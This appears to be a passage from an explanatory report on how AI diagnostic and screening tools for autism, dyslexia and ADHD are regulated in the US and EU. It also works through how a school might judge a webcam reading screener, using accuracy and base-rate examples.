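In the United States, a product that helps to diagnose autism is a medical device. A new kind of device is automatically in class III, the strictest, unless the FDA places it lower. In June 2021 the FDA put an autism aid from Cognoa, now sold as Canvas Dx, in class II (Federal Register, 2022), on condition that it and all later devices of its type meet *special controls*. These controls are now in section 882.1491 of the federal device regulations.

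Under the FDA's special controls, manufacturers must test the device clinically in the conditions where it will be used, and measure its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values against a reference diagnosis. They must describe the algorithm in detail, show that the intended users can operate the device correctly, and explain how they chose the cut-offs. The label must state that the device is not intended as a stand-alone diagnostic. The order also lists the harms the FDA wanted to prevent, including a false positive that delays the diagnosis of the child's actual condition.

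Later devices of the same type can take a shorter route, called 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The 2026 clearance documents reproduced by Innolitics compare EarliPoint with the company's own previous version. The special controls still applied, and the company ran a new trial in older children. But if the earlier product was only moderately accurate, an equivalent one need not be better, and several small declines in a row could each pass as equivalent. *Digital Mental Health* advises clinicians to interpret FDA authorisation "as a regulatory permission to market, not as evidence of clinical effectiveness."

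The requirements differ between neighbouring types of device, as the current text in eCFR's *Neurological Diagnostic Devices* shows.

| Type of device | Repeatability | Construct validity | Sensitivity and specificity | Safeguard against stand-alone use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism diagnosis aids (882.1491) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required | Statement on the label |
| Brain-wave aids for psychiatric conditions (882.1440) | Required, with intraclass correlations | Not mentioned | Required | Warning, and a design that prevents it |
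| Eye-movement aids for brain injury (882.1455) | Required | Not mentioned | Required | Warning |
| Computerised cognitive tests (882.1470) | On the label, if available | On the label, if available | On the label, if available | Warning |
| Cognitive tests for concussion (882.1471) | Required | Required | Not mentioned | Warning |

The autism rule is the only one in the table that doesn't mention repeatability. The FDA wrote it with Cognoa's device in mind, which works from questionnaires and home videos, and this may explain the omission. EarliPoint, an eye tracker, later entered the same class, although an eye tracker for brain injury must come with test-retest data. The FDA could add this requirement to the autism rule by copying one line from the brain-injury rule.

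The brain-wave rule, which covers devices such as NEBA, is the strictest of the five. But it would not have revealed the main weakness of the theta/beta ratio, whose scores were repeatable but only weakly related to ADHD.

No rule in the table explicitly requires separate accuracy figures for boys and girls, a test by an independent team, or a comparison of clinicians' decisions with and without the reading. The autism rule requires predictive values but doesn't specify a base rate. EarliPoint's positive predictive value of 81%, for example, holds only where about half of the children tested have autism.

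After releasing a device, manufacturers must report harmful events to the FDA, and some software changes need a new clearance. Event reports work well for injuries such as burns, but they are a poor way to find false positives, which usually go unnoticed (section 4).

A reading test sold to schools as an educational product, with no claim to diagnose dyslexia, would normally fall outside these device rules altogether.

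### What European law requires, and when

In the European Union, software intended for diagnosis is a medical device, and its maker must carry out a clinical evaluation and monitor its performance after sale. An independent inspection organisation called a *notified body* must also check most such software. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the official guidance on medical AI, explains that devices requiring this check usually count as high-risk under the AI Act too. Manufacturers can use one quality system for both medical device law and the AI Act, but must meet the requirements of each in full.

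According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AI Act adds several duties for providers of high-risk systems. They must manage risks and data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and monitor the system after sale. The system must also be transparent, accurate, robust and secure, and allow human oversight. These duties relate to most of the eight stages, but the Act sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity and does not require providers to show that people make better decisions with the system.

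The duties are also still in the future. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets these dates:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, including those for education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
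| Other high-risk systems that were already on the market | Only if their design changes significantly |

Under the rule in the last row, a supplier that launches a screener in early 2027 and does not change its design could keep supplying private schools without ever meeting these duties, while state schools, if they count as public authorities, would be covered by August 2030. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would correct a fault.

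Technical standards are late as well. A provider that follows an official *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared so far. The rest are still in development, so Europe has no agreed method for measuring whether such a system is accurate enough.

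The rules for medical AI may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The proposal was still under debate in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

For schools, the high-risk list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education suits a person. A reading screener probably belongs there if its results steer what a pupil is taught. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the teacher's final say, which suppliers often cite, does not exempt a system. A provider can claim an exemption if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Software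 that scores each child's reading from eye movements would have difficulty qualifying.

### Professional and reporting standards

Psychologists and researchers have standards of their own, which do not have the force of law but are often more demanding.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing (2014) | Repeatability, validity for each proposed use, fairness, consequences of testing | Data leakage, external validation of trained models, frequent software updates |
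| American Psychological Association's ethical guidance on AI (2025) | Consent, privacy, bias, checking the output, professional responsibility | The type and amount of evidence that is enough |
| STARD-AI (2025) | How to report a study of diagnostic accuracy | Repeatability over time, effect on decisions, monitoring |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | How to report the building and testing of a prediction model | Accuracy of the instrument, effect on decisions, monitoring |
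| PROBAST+AI (2025) | How to judge whether a study of a prediction model is biased or irrelevant to the intended users | Repeatability over time, effect on decisions, monitoring |

The Testing Standards, published jointly by three American professional associations, come closest to covering the first seven stages. They treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score, so evidence that a gaze test ranks pupils by reading level doesn't justify using it to diagnose dyslexia. They also say publishers should give the standard error of measurement near each cut-off and estimate what percentage of people would receive the same label if they took the test twice. Both figures would help clinicians a great deal. For a test that sorts children into categories, that percentage is easier to interpret than an intraclass correlation. The Standards also say that a decision with a major impact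 on a pupil should never depend on a single test score.

Under the Association's guidance, psychologists in health care should inform clients about the use of AI, examine tools for bias and accuracy, and keep responsibility for the final judgement. They will still need the other three documents to learn what a good accuracy study looks like.

STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI are reporting checklists with 40 and 27 items respectively. Authors who follow them must disclose where the data came from, how they divided it between training and testing, and who dropped out. STARD-AI also covers unclear results, so a reader can see whether the authors left borderline cases out of the headline figures. Following a checklist doesn't make a study good, because a team could complete every item and accurately describe a test of 40 volunteers that gives no evidence of how well the readings work in a clinic.

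People who read such studies can assess them with PROBAST+AI, which has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the participants, the measurements, the outcome and the analysis. A reviewer using it would mark down a study that put the same child's recordings in both the training and the test data.

None of these three documents deals with what happens once a professional sees the reading. Separate checklists cover how to report studies of that, including DECIDE-AI (2022) for small early studies in clinics and CONSORT-AI (2020) for randomised trials. Evidence for the later stages is scarce mainly because few teams run the studies, not because reporting guidance is lacking.

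### A school is offered a webcam reading screener

Suppose a supplier offers a primary school a product that records pupils through their laptop cameras as they read for five minutes, then marks some of them "at risk of dyslexia". The supplier advertises 95% accuracy. The school has 200 pupils in the relevant years and employs no statistician.

The 95% means little without a base rate (section 1). The school can find out more with the following questions.

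| Question for the supplier | An answer that helps | An answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| What does "correct" mean in your accuracy figure? | A specialist's assessment or a named reading test, made without seeing the screener's result | The supplier can't say, or the screener was compared with its own earlier results |
| Which pupils did you test? | Whole year groups, including middling readers | Only very weak and good readers |
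| Did you test on webcams like ours? | Results from ordinary laptops in classrooms, including pupils with glasses | Results only from infrared trackers |
| How many pupils got no usable result? | A number, with those pupils included in the accuracy figures | "Poor recordings are excluded" |
| How often does the label change on a second try? | The share that changed after a week or more | No repeat testing, or only two halves of one session |
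| Has anyone outside the company tested it? | A published study of the version on sale, on children who played no part in training it | Only the company's own training data |
| How does it do for pupils who are learning our language? | Separate figures, or a clear instruction not to use it for them | "The software is unbiased" |
| What does it add to a one-minute word-reading test? | A study in which the same pupils took both | No comparison |
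| What happens when you update it? | Notice in advance, old results rescored, the right to postpone | Scores may change without notice |
| What else does it report, and what happens to the video? | Reading measures only, with prompt deletion and no other use | Boredom, mood or engagement scores, or reuse of the video without permission |

Some answers in the right-hand column are more serious than others. In the European Union, a screener that also reports pupils' emotions would probably break the ban on emotion recognition in schools, so the school could not use that function. A missing comparison with a word-reading test matters less if the school mainly wants to save staff time. If a supplier cannot answer some questions because its product is new, it could offer the screener free as part of a study, with parents' consent.

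The school should also ask the supplier what the product is for. If the contract states that it helps to diagnose dyslexia, the product is probably a medical device in Europe, and the supplier should be able to show its CE mark. If the contract describes it as a measure of reading fluency, the words "at risk of dyslexia" should not appear in the product's reports. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes non-binding questions for schools about oversight, privacy and fairness, which are useful for the parts of the decision that don't concern accuracy.

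Before the school signs a contract, it can run a small trial in which two classes of 30 take the test twice, a fortnight apart, to see how many recordings fail and how many labels change. If 12 of the 60 pupils get no usable result, the true failure rate is probably between 12% and 32%, which rules out a supplier's claim of 2%. The trial can't measure sensitivity, because only about six of the 60 pupils will have dyslexia.

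Suppose a dyslexia screener has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in ordinary classes, and a school uses it on 200 pupils, 20 of whom have dyslexia. The software flags 16 of those 20, and also 36 of the 180 pupils without dyslexia. Fewer than a third of the 52 flagged pupils have dyslexia, and the software misses four pupils who do.

The teacher then listens to a flagged pupil read, gives the one-minute word-reading test, asks whether anyone has tested the pupil's eyesight and hearing, and considers how long the pupil has been learning the language. If the word-reading test were also 80% sensitive and specific, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first test, about 20 pupils would fail both, 13 of them with dyslexia. In practice the two tests would share some mistakes, because both respond to slow reading, so the second would remove fewer false alarms. Pupils who fail both get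 extra teaching, and those who don't improve see a specialist.

A flag should not lead to the word "dyslexia" in the pupil's record, a lower reading group, or a letter telling parents that their child has a disorder. Because the test also misses four pupils, a teacher who was already worried about a child should still refer that child after a negative result.

### Is it worse to wait?

The eight stages take years, and a child who can't read at seven falls further behind each term. If a reading is even moderately informative, withholding it until someone has run a trial in 150 schools harms the families who are waiting. Clinicians and teachers already make decisions on weaker evidence, including first impressions that nobody has validated.

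This argument is right about the harm of waiting, but it assumes that the reading shortens the wait. If the clinic in section 5, with 100 children waiting, half of them with ADHD, assesses one child a week, the average wait is about 50 weeks. Using QbTest only to decide who goes first would not change that average, because the 60 or so children who test positive would wait 30 weeks on average and the other 40 would wait 80.

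The average wait for children with ADHD would fall from 50 weeks to about 40. But children with ADHD who tested negative would wait 30 weeks longer than before, and the queue would stay the same length. Only something that frees clinicians' time, such as the faster appointments in the AQUA trial, can shorten it.

Using a reading to reorder a queue is much less risky than using it to remove children from the queue, because every child is eventually assessed and a mistake delays a diagnosis by months rather than preventing it. Reordering can therefore require less evidence. The clinic needs to know how accurate the reading is among children in that queue, how often recordings fail, and whether any group would be pushed to the back. It also needs a rule that lets a clinician move an urgent case forward regardless of the reading. To turn children away, or to diagnose them with less clinical assessment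 than usual, a clinic needs evidence from every stage, including a trial, because nobody may look at those children again.

Offering extra reading practice seems to need the least evidence, since practice does no harm to a child who didn't need it. But in the school above, teaching the 52 flagged pupils in groups of four, with two half-hour sessions each, would take 13 staff hours a week. Children whose difficulties a teacher had already noticed might have to share those hours with 36 who don't have dyslexia. That is a good reason to do the one-minute check first, even for extra practice.

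A local authority can also test a screener while introducing it. An authority that wants to use one in 150 schools will rarely manage to introduce it everywhere in a single term. If it draws lots to decide which 75 schools start this year and which start next year, it can compare how well pupils read in the two groups before the second group begins. This gives the authority a randomised trial, which the supplier never ran, and no school waits longer than it would have under an ordinary rollout.
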